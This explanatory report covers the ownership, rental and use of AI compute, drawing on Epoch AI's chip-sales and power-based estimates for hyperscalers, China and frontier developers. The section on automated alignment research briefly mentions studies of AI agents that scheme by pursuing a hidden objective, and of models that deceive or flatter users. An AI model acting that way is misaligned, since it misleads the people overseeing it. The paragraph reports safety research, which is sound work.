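# Who holds the world's AI compute, and what that implies for automated alignment research

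## Owning, renting and using AI compute

AI compute is the processing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, and a few technology companies own most of those chips. They rent out much of this capacity to other companies, some of which sell their models' output to the public, businesses and researchers. The shares held by firms, governments and universities therefore depend on whether one counts owning chips, renting them or using the models that run on them. These shares have begun to matter for AI safety research because AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own by writing and running code, now do some of that research and need chips to do it.

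### What the chips do, and how to add them up

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the arithmetic inside neural networks, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. It does many of these calculations at once, whereas an ordinary processor does only a few at a time. The leading accelerators are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, named after the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. Developers need them for training, which sets a model's internal numbers, and for inference, which is running the finished model to produce output.

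The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes open data on the industry, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia made about half of these chips, but they provided over 66% of the computing capacity. The gap between chip generations is even larger. Nvidia's H100 from 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 from 2016 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so one H100 could do the work of about a hundred P100s.

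A chip's speed depends on the format of the numbers it processes. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains that formats with more bits (zeros and ones) are more precise but take more storage and computation. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the number of operations a chip can do each second. AI developers have moved over time from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and even 4-bit ones, so comparing two chips' speeds is of little use unless both are measured in the same format.

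The H100-equivalent (H100e) settles on 8-bit operations and takes the H100 as its yardstick. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the H100's peak at 1,979 trillion such operations a second, which gives the formula:

*H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ 1,979 trillion*

Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299 trillion operations per second, or about 0.66 H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed instead. These figures are all manufacturers' peak ratings, which leave out memory and the links between chips. Both also affect how fast a model runs in practice.

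According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a laboratory with 1 million H100e could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

### One cluster and three ways to count it

Amazon owns a data-centre campus in Indiana, part of what it calls Project Rainier, and rents it to Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic is probably the only large tenant. At the end of 2025 the campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI counts as 470,000 H100e (the formula above gives about 460,000 from the rounded chip count). If a university researcher pays to use Claude through Anthropic's API, and Anthropic runs the model in Indiana, the researcher's experiment uses chips that neither the university nor Anthropic owns.

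| Role | In this example | What the role controls | Sector, if one counts by this role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Amazon | Who may rent the chips, and on what terms | Other firms |
| Renter | Anthropic | What runs on the chips during the lease | Frontier developers |
| Final user | University researcher | What to ask of the model, and how much output to buy | Academia |

The "user" of AI chips usually means the organisation whose research, training or products run on them, whoever owns them. When a developer sells model output, both the developer and the customer fit this definition, because the output is the developer's product and also part of the customer's research. Epoch AI (2026) counts only the developer as the user in its estimates. That is sensible for working out how large the next training run could be, but less helpful for showing who can do research with AI, because it includes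 all the paying customers' use in the developer's total.

Unlike the final user, the renter can also decide what the chips are used for. Anthropic can move chips from serving customers to running its own experiments, while the university researcher can only choose how much output to buy.

Actual arrangements are often more complicated than the Indiana one. Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute and allocates some of it internally to its laboratory Google DeepMind, with no lease. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of the company's total. Meta owns a large fleet and rents more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller clouds and then rents it out again. In 2026 xAI, by then part of SpaceX,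 agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, so Anthropic now uses chips owned by a direct rival.

Cloud companies also sell the developers' models through their own APIs. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts that compute as Anthropic's. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI leaves out the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, because OpenAI did not pay for them and, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue. Including or excluding this compute may change either developer's figure by 10 to 25%.

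By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none, but together they probably used 15 to 20% of the chips then installed and running. Ownership figures therefore greatly understate the compute available to two of the world's best-supplied AI laboratories.

### The sectors, and the holders that fit them badly

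Frontier developers are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable models. Epoch AI would include both the developers with the most compute and those with less that still compete on capability, such as the leading Chinese laboratories, but its estimates so far cover only five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. DeepMind therefore counts as a frontier developer, while Google's cloud and advertising businesses fall in the second sector, other firms. This sector also includes the rest of the five big owners, which the industry calls hyperscalers, along with the neoclouds (newer and smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips) and ordinary businesses that buy chips for themselves.

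The government sector consists of ministries, agencies and state-owned laboratories. Academia consists of universities and the computing centres they run, alone or jointly. Non-profit research groups are independent institutes and charities outside the other four sectors. Epoch's ownership data has no separate entry for universities or non-profit groups, so any chips they hold are counted under "Other".

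National laboratories are hard to classify as either government or academic, because the state owns the machines but many of the scientists who use them work at universities. Epoch AI classifies the US national laboratories as scientific research organisations. It notes that their GPU clusters run traditional supercomputer tasks as well as AI work, so even a complete list of their chips would overstate the compute they devote to AI.

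State-backed companies are a bigger problem for classification because the sums are larger. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for compute projects that governments outside the United States support to serve national interests. These projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025. Companies appear to own most of them, so counting the whole 15% as government compute would overstate the public sector's share several times over, while counting it all as private would ignore the influence that a sponsoring state may have over who gets to use the chips. In the same data, the label "China" covers chips sold to companies in mainland China and doesn't imply state ownership. Joint ownership also complicates classification within the private sector. For instance, outside investors will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data centre, though Epoch attributes such sites to the technology company.

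When a research team spans institutions, the affiliations listed on its paper are a weak guide to whose chips it used. For example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) list Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley as their affiliations in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

### Alignment research by AI agents

Alignment research is work on making AI systems safe and faithful to the goals people intend for them. It is automated to the extent that AI agents do the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, sketches a full programme of automated alignment research. Many copies of the current agent work alongside human researchers on alignment techniques for the next agent. The programme ends with an estimate of the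 probability that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). At first the agents optimise safety scores and build tests, while people choose the research directions and weigh the evidence. Later the agents also propose research directions and increasingly put together the safety assessment.

A small version of the early stage already exists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours on a single fault in a small model, such as deception or sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent reads the literature, proposes a training method, trains the model for about half an hour on one H200 (another Nvidia Hopper chip), receives a score and tries again.

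Such research needs chips both to run the agent and to run its experiment. Chen and colleagues estimate that the agent's inference cost about $4 an hour, excluding training runs, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. At prices like these, a group can add research hours by buying compute instead of hiring, so the amount of alignment research it does may come to depend as much on its chips as on its staff. AI research in general shows a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and it calls compute "another gating factor for progress". The figure covers all of OpenAI's research, with no separate number for alignment, and it measures how long agents ran, which may be a poor guide to what they achieved.

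The need for human involvement remains a limit regardless of compute. In OpenAI's data, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A harder problem, according to Bowkis and colleagues, is that much alignment work has no clear test of success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed, so more agent output could contain more errors that nobody catches. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can score, which avoids much of this problem, but their results therefore provide little evidence about alignment work that lacks a clear test.

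### Why most figures for chip holdings are estimates

No public register lists who has which chips. Companies rarely disclose what they buy from Nvidia, as Epoch AI explains in its method for estimating ownership, and Nvidia reports groups of customers without naming them. It said that hyperscalers accounted for slightly over 50% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, but outside analysts have to estimate the split among the five. Much of the hardware also reaches its final owner through server manufacturers. The hyperscalers publish their capital spending, but they do not break out AI chips, and Amazon's total includes warehouses for its retail business. Meta did give a chip figure in January 2024, when it said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, but it never confirmed whether it had.

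Developers also disclose little about their compute. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have published its capacity over several years, and it reported electrical power (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), which analysts must convert into chips. The main figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors, so it may be biased.

Estimators therefore work from indirect evidence and report a range. They assign each uncertain input a range of plausible values, draw a value from each range many times, and recalculate the total each time. The median of these totals is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles bound the 90% interval, which the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.19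 million. For Google DeepMind, the median is 1.58 million and the interval is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between the laboratory and the rest of the company. The intervals also depend partly on judgement, and Epoch AI concedes that the choice of input ranges involves "some guesswork".

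## Estimates from chip sales: who owns the accelerators

The most detailed public estimate of who owns AI chips starts from the accounts of the companies that sell them. Epoch AI builds it in two stages. Its AI Chip Sales dataset, which it released in January 2026, estimates how many chips each designer has sold. Its AI Chip Owners dataset, from April 2026, divides those chips among the buyers. An owner's holding is then a sum over chip types:

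*Owner's H100e = sum over chip types of (chips sold × owner's share × H100e per chip)*

For most chips, both the number sold and each owner's share are estimates. An error in the number sold makes every owner's total too high or too low, while an error in the shares attributes one owner's compute to another.

### From revenue to a count of chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely its unit sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales dataset therefore starts with the "compute" part of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which excludes networking equipment and came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts 1 to 5% for software and cloud services, then splits the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For example, they put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and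 at nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the next quarter. Epoch AI then divides each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips.

The prices come from journalists and analysts, whose reports vary a good deal. For 2024, Epoch AI uses $25,000 to $32,000 per chip for the H100 and the H200, its successor with more memory. Blackwell chips mostly come in racks of 72, which analysts price at about $2.6 million to $3.5 million each. Part of that pays for networking and other components, so Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 per chip for the B200, the first main Blackwell model.

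The revenue model can be checked against a statement by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals differ by only about 2%, but the model's Blackwell count is 15% too low, which is a more serious error than the high Hopper count because each Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100e. The check is also less independent than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a bug fix in January 2026 raised the Hopper count above Huang's number, and Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back almost to where it had been.

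TPUs need a different approach, because Google designs them for its own data centres and doesn't disclose how many it has. Google buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that turns its designs into finished products. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025, of which around 65%, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of this to Google. It then works out a price per chip by adding up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and assembly, and allowing for Broadcom's profit:

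*Price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)*

At a 60% margin, a TPUv7 that costs Broadcom $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500, close to Epoch AI's median of $12,000.

For Amazon, Epoch AI relies on a February 2026 disclosure that over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". It uses much the same method for AMD as for Nvidia, although AMD doesn't separate its AI chips from its server processors in its accounts. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' unit counts.

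These designers and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese one, had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, over 10 million of it in that year. The dataset leaves out Intel, start-ups such as Cerebras, and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute.

### Dividing Nvidia's chips among its customers

Custom chips are easy to assign to owners. All TPUs are counted as Google's and all Trainium chips as Amazon's, since neither company appears to have sold many to outsiders by the end of 2025. Huawei's chips are assigned to Chinese customers as a group. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the total, are much harder to divide among owners.

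Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership dataset starts with Nvidia's remarks about its largest customers. For most of 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta. Because the earlier figure excluded Meta, the two figures imply that the five companies' combined share fell, from around 60% to about 53% by Epoch AI's estimate.

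The split among the five comes from analysts at Bloomberg and at Omdia, a market research firm. Bloomberg estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025. Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024: 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle. Omdia's counts may cover only part of the year, as its total for Nvidia is well below Epoch AI's. Epoch AI therefore uses only the proportions between the companies and scales them so that the five account for 45% of Nvidia's revenue.

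| Company | Bloomberg: share of Nvidia's total revenue | Omdia, as scaled by Epoch AI | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: share of data-centre revenue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 18% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 8.4% | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 7.4% | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 5.6% | 6.3% | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | no estimate | 4.7% | about 5% | 7–8% |

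For example, Epoch AI puts Microsoft's share of Nvidia's total revenue at 19% and converts this to a share of data-centre revenue. It assumes that hyperscalers buy none of the gaming chips included in the total. Data centres brought in 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue works out to 19 ÷ 0.88, or 21.6%, which Epoch AI enters as 21%.

One more step turns revenue into chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less for servers than neoclouds do. If discounted buyers make up a share *h* of the market and their discount is *d*, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar, by a factor of:

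*(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)*

If *h* is one half, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. Microsoft's 21% of revenue then corresponds to about 22% of the chips, excluding the models Nvidia makes for China.

Meta's purchase plan offers a partial check on the analysts' estimates, which imply that Meta accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024, about 12.5% of the roughly 2.7 million that Epoch AI thinks Nvidia sold that year. The two shares are close, but a plan is weak evidence of what the company bought, and Meta's share of Hopper chips may have differed from its share of everything Nvidia sold.

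The analysts' estimates stop in early 2025, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute that year as in 2024. To estimate later shares, Epoch AI looks at capital spending. If Meta had kept an 11% share, purchases from Nvidia would have taken up a smaller part of its capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. This seems unlikely, since AI presumably drove most of the growth in that spending. A share of about 13% avoids this drop. Oracle's capital spending was about half of Meta's, but a larger part of it went on computing equipment because Oracle leases its buildings, so Epoch AI gives it 7 to 8%. At that share, Oracle would have bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, the data centre in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle was filling with chips for OpenAI held about 250,000 H100e, or about half of that total, which is plausible for Oracle's largest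 project.

The shares for 2025 are rough. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got about 18% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta. Both were below the shares it adopted, Microsoft's by three points. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was around $200 billion that year, so the gap for Microsoft is about $6 billion of hardware. The adjustments for Amazon and Google are also hard to follow. Epoch AI says it moved Amazon up a point and Google down a point, then added about two points to each, yet it reports both at about 9%.

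AMD's customers are less well documented than Nvidia's. Omdia attributes about half of 2024 sales of AMD's main AI chip to Meta and 30% to Microsoft. Epoch AI treats these as high-end estimates and assumes a range of 30% to 60% for Meta's share in 2025.

Simulating both the chip totals and the customer shares then gives a median and a 90% interval for each owner. Epoch AI's *FAQ* cautions against comparing these intervals directly. Two companies' intervals may overlap even when there is little doubt which has more Nvidia chips, because much of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and that affects both companies' estimates alike.

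### Holdings at the end of 2025

According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers' ownership share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025. That is the latest quarter Epoch AI uses for ownership shares, because its figures for the first quarter of 2026 were not yet final.

Google was well ahead of the others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at around 5 million H100e. TPUs account for almost 4 million of these, with a 90% interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Meta's holdings were near 2.3 million. The size of Google's lead depends on how one compares TPUs with Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI notes that the H100e conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck. Memory often matters more for inference, so Google's lead could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

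The table below collects these estimates. Each company's share, the hyperscaler total and the last row are simple arithmetic based on a world total of 20 million.

| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | about 14.2 million | 71% |
| – of which Google | about 5 million | about 25% |
| – of which Meta | about 2.3 million | about 12% |
| Chinese customers, official purchases | about 1.1 million | just over 5% |
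| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | about 4% |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | about 3% |
| Everyone else, including smuggled chips | about 3.3 million | about 16% |

These totals mostly count chips sold, and some of those chips were not yet running at the end of 2025 because installation can take weeks or months. Epoch AI also does not subtract chips that owners have retired, although it expects the effect to be small while sales grow so fast. The totals leave out Nvidia's stock of unsold or undelivered hardware, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

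### Chinese customers and smuggled chips

The "China" category counts only chips bought through official channels. It includes the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls, and 10 to 20% of the A100s that Nvidia sold before those controls began in 2022. It also includes AMD's chip for the Chinese market and all of Huawei's AI chips.

Epoch AI puts the official Nvidia purchases since 2022 at about 400,000 H100e. That total is low relative to the number of chips because the export controls limited their performance. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for over $12 billion. An early edition of Epoch AI's sales data counts each H20 as 0.15 H100e, so those chips amount to about 150,000 H100e.

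Huawei has since become the larger supplier. Epoch AI estimates that it sold 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 chips for 2025, close to the chip count Epoch AI uses, whereas the US Commerce Department put the number at 200,000. If the department were right, China's official share of world compute would be under 4%. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Epoch AI's own figure could still be too high, because it assumes that Huawei sold every chip it made.

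Smuggled chips have to be estimated separately, from indirect evidence, because neither Nvidia nor the buyers report them as Chinese sales. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought over 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024. In 2026 the US Department of Justice accused several employees of Supermicro, a company that assembles servers, of shipping at least $500 million and possibly up to $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to China. Trade records are another clue, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

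Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e entered China illegally over those two years. It assumes Nvidia correctly identified its sales to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI, so the smuggled chips must have come from sales to other customers, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. The Malaysian gap of $3.2 billion would pay for only about 90,000 H100s at $35,000 each, a typical public price for an H100 in a server. To reach even the low end of the estimate, chips must also have entered by other routes, or some must have been newer models that provide more compute per dollar.

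Nvidia has recorded the revenue from these chips, so they are part of the world total. Counting them as Chinese moves them out of the "everyone else" row and raises China's share from just over 5% to between 7% and 14%. This range leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and American rules allowed such renting as of early 2026. Even at the top of the range, all Chinese companies together would own little more than half as much as Google.

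### The owners that the data do not separate

CoreWeave is the only neocloud with a separate estimate, because it publishes more about its fleet than its competitors. It reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI converts the added megawatts into chips and estimates 781,000 H100e in operation, or about 852,000 including chips awaiting installation. At typical rental prices, the chips in operation would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

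Nobody has published a full breakdown of the remaining 3.3 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks that other neoclouds, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, may own most of it. That is hard to reconcile with a third-party estimate, cited by CoreWeave, that CoreWeave is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If both are right, a large part of the remainder must belong to neoclouds elsewhere or to many very small ones. Many of the sovereign AI projects overlap with this group. Businesses that buy their own chips account for some of the rest. Tesla, for example, reported the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training in September 2025.

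The remainder also sets a ceiling on what governments, universities and non-profit groups outside China can own. Smuggled chips account for 0.3 to 1.6 million of the 3.3 million H100e, which leaves 1.7 to 3 million for all the neoclouds except CoreWeave, all other businesses, and the public and non-profit sectors. This is 8 to 15% of the world total, and most of it probably belongs to companies. The ceiling is approximate because it comes from subtracting several uncertain numbers from another, but it would have to be off by several million H100e for these sectors to be comparable to the hyperscalers.

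### How the estimates have changed

In October 2024, Epoch AI published a much simpler estimate, using data up to July of that year. It attributed about $90 billion of Nvidia's $111 billion in data-centre revenue since early 2022 to AI chips. It then treated every chip sold in 2022 as an A100 and every later one as an H100, which gave a total of about 3 million H100e for Nvidia. The only other chips it counted were Google's TPUs. It left out Amazon's Trainium because there was no public evidence that Amazon had deployed it on a large scale. Epoch AI compared the chips by their 16-bit speed instead of the 8-bit speed it uses now.

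The old figure for Nvidia is close to the newer estimate. The newer method tracks each chip model and its price separately, and its quarterly medians in the Epoch AI data from January 2026 add up to about 2.9 million H100e by the end of July 2024. Both methods start from the same revenue, so the agreement mostly shows that the older method's shortcuts caused little error.

The world total has risen quickly since then. The sales dataset put the total above 15 million H100e when it came out in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The later figure of 20 million includes more recent sales but also reflects two large revisions to the method.

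The first revision, in late January, raised Epoch AI's estimate of total TPU compute by 36%, after experts advised that Google moves to new chip generations faster than the model had assumed. The second cut the Trainium2 count from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, based on a disclosure by Amazon. In January, Epoch AI had noted that it was "relatively confident" of more than 2 million. The difference of 1.1 million chips equals about 0.7 million H100e, which is under 4% of the world total but a large part of Amazon's holdings.

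For most of the 90% intervals in the sales dataset, the upper end is about twice the lower end. The TPU revision suggests that some of these intervals may be too narrow. The earlier estimate of TPU compute was about 26% below the revised one, while the current interval for Google's TPUs extends only about 20% below the median. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, which it can check against company disclosures, so the world total is probably more reliable than the estimated holdings of a company that relies heavily on its own chips.

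### Growth in 2026 and direct sales of TPUs

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect the wait for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

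These rates are for new sales. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock tripled in 2025. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times those of 2025, the stock would reach roughly 45 to 53 million H100e by the end of the year, and the chips counted in the ownership shares above would make up less than half of it. The shares could therefore change substantially within a year.

TPUs are one reason to expect such a change. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equal to 2 million H100e and twice the compute of the previous quarter. That quarter added about half as much TPU compute as Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. By another November estimate, the world's capacity to run inference for AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute measured by peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. This suggests that growth in H100e understates what the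 new chips can do for agents.

Some of these TPUs will not belong to Google. Until the end of 2025, outside customers could only rent TPUs, so it was reasonable to assign all of them to Google. But SemiAnalysis reported that Google would begin selling TPU systems to other companies and that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs. Broadcom disclosed that Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips in late 2025 and early 2026. By September 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was telling analysts that shipments of this chip for Anthropic were increasing (Constellation Research, *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*).

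Tan had earlier pointed to 1 gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts this into roughly 600,000 TPUv7 chips, or 10 to 20% of the year's likely TPU production. At 2.3 H100e each, that would be about 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI's old rule would count all of these chips as Google's, and Anthropic would still appear to own almost nothing. Epoch AI plans to change the rule for 2026.

The TPU estimate depends on isolating Google's part of Broadcom's revenue. This was fairly easy when Google accounted for about 90% of Broadcom's custom accelerators, but Broadcom is now also increasing shipments of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reported that the company's AI chip revenue reached $16.7 billion in a single quarter. Broadcom doesn't publish the split between customers, so the estimate will require new evidence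 about them.

It may also be unclear who owns the chips that Anthropic orders. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance computing capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic. The first $35 billion, for Anthropic's 1 gigawatt, closed in June 2026. Under its usual treatment of joint ownership, Epoch AI would count Anthropic as the owner even if investors held part of the legal title. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic has also secured access to roughly 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, but access could mean buying the chips or renting them.

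## Estimates from power and spending: what frontier developers use

Ownership data show little about OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (September 2026) instead estimates the total compute available to each of five American developers for research, training and inference, including chips that are sometimes idle. Each estimate starts from the evidence available: electrical power for OpenAI and Anthropic, the parent company's fleet for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, and individual data centres for SpaceXAI.

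| Developer | Median H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet, and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet, and a guess at the laboratory's share |
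| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's statements about two data-centre campuses |

### OpenAI's power and its cloud bill

OpenAI put its data-centre power at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into compute with a calculation of this form:

*H100e = power ÷ (server watts per chip × overhead) × H100e per chip*

The overhead factor, about 1.14, covers networking and other computing equipment outside the servers. An H100 uses 1,275 watts of server power, so a megawatt supports about 690 of them. A Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks uses 1,833 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt supports about 1,210 H100e. The same power can therefore support quite different amounts of compute, depending on how new the chips are.

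OpenAI has not disclosed its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched the mix Nvidia had sold outside China about a quarter earlier, and that OpenAI kept its older chips because it mostly rents on multi-year contracts. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that the 1.9 gigawatts covers computing equipment alone and 10% that it also includes cooling and the rest of the building. If it includes them, the estimate falls to just over 1 million H100e. After accounting for this and making smaller adjustments for rounding and accuracy, Epoch AI's median estimate for the power of the computing equipment is 1,950 megawatts. At an average of about 890 H100e per megawatt, that is 1.74 million H100e.

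A separate calculation starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because spending was growing quickly, the total for 2025 understates what OpenAI was paying by December. On steady exponential growth, it would have reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by then. At roughly $1.70 per H100e for each hour, this rate would pay for 1.64 million H100e, the median of Epoch AI's spending model. (The $24 billion and the $1.70 are simple arithmetic that illustrates the method. Epoch AI samples a range of growth paths and prices.)

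The two medians for 2025 differ by 6%, and their main inputs come from different sources, so the agreement is good evidence that the estimate is about right. Some of that agreement is probably luck, because for the end of 2024 the spending model gives 506,000 H100e and the power model 384,000, a gap of about 30%. The spending model also has a wider interval for 2025, from 1.14 to 2.41 million H100e. Epoch AI uses the power model for its headline figure because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power directly, while annual spending first has to be converted to a year-end rate.

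### Google, Meta and SpaceX: dividing a parent's fleet

For Google DeepMind, the calculation begins with everything Google owns and works down to one laboratory. Epoch AI's ownership data give Google 4.98 million H100e. It assumes that 69% of these chips were running at the end of 2025 and that DeepMind used 46% of the running chips:

*4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 = 1.58 million H100e*

The 46% is an average over the cloud business, which takes about half of the compute, and the rest of the company. DeepMind accounts for part of the cloud half because that business sells access to Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, to other companies. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's part at 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest:

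*0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46*

Only one of the inputs for DeepMind is a company disclosure, while OpenAI's estimate starts from one and needs smaller corrections.

| Estimate | Input | Median | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Data-centre power | 1,900 megawatts | OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI | Correction if the figure includes cooling | × 0.99 | Judgement |
| OpenAI | Mix of chips | Nvidia's sales a quarter earlier | Assumption |
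| DeepMind | Google's total fleet | 4.98 million H100e | Estimate from chip sales |
| DeepMind | Share of the fleet running | 69% | Assumed installation time |
| DeepMind | Cloud business's share | 50% | Google's disclosure |
| DeepMind | DeepMind's part of the cloud half | 35% | Guess from rivals' sales |
| DeepMind | DeepMind's part of the rest | 57% | Guess from accounts and analysts |

The cloud half may have held around 2 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks Google sold less AI to businesses than OpenAI or Anthropic did, so serving Gemini to business customers probably took less than 1 million H100e.

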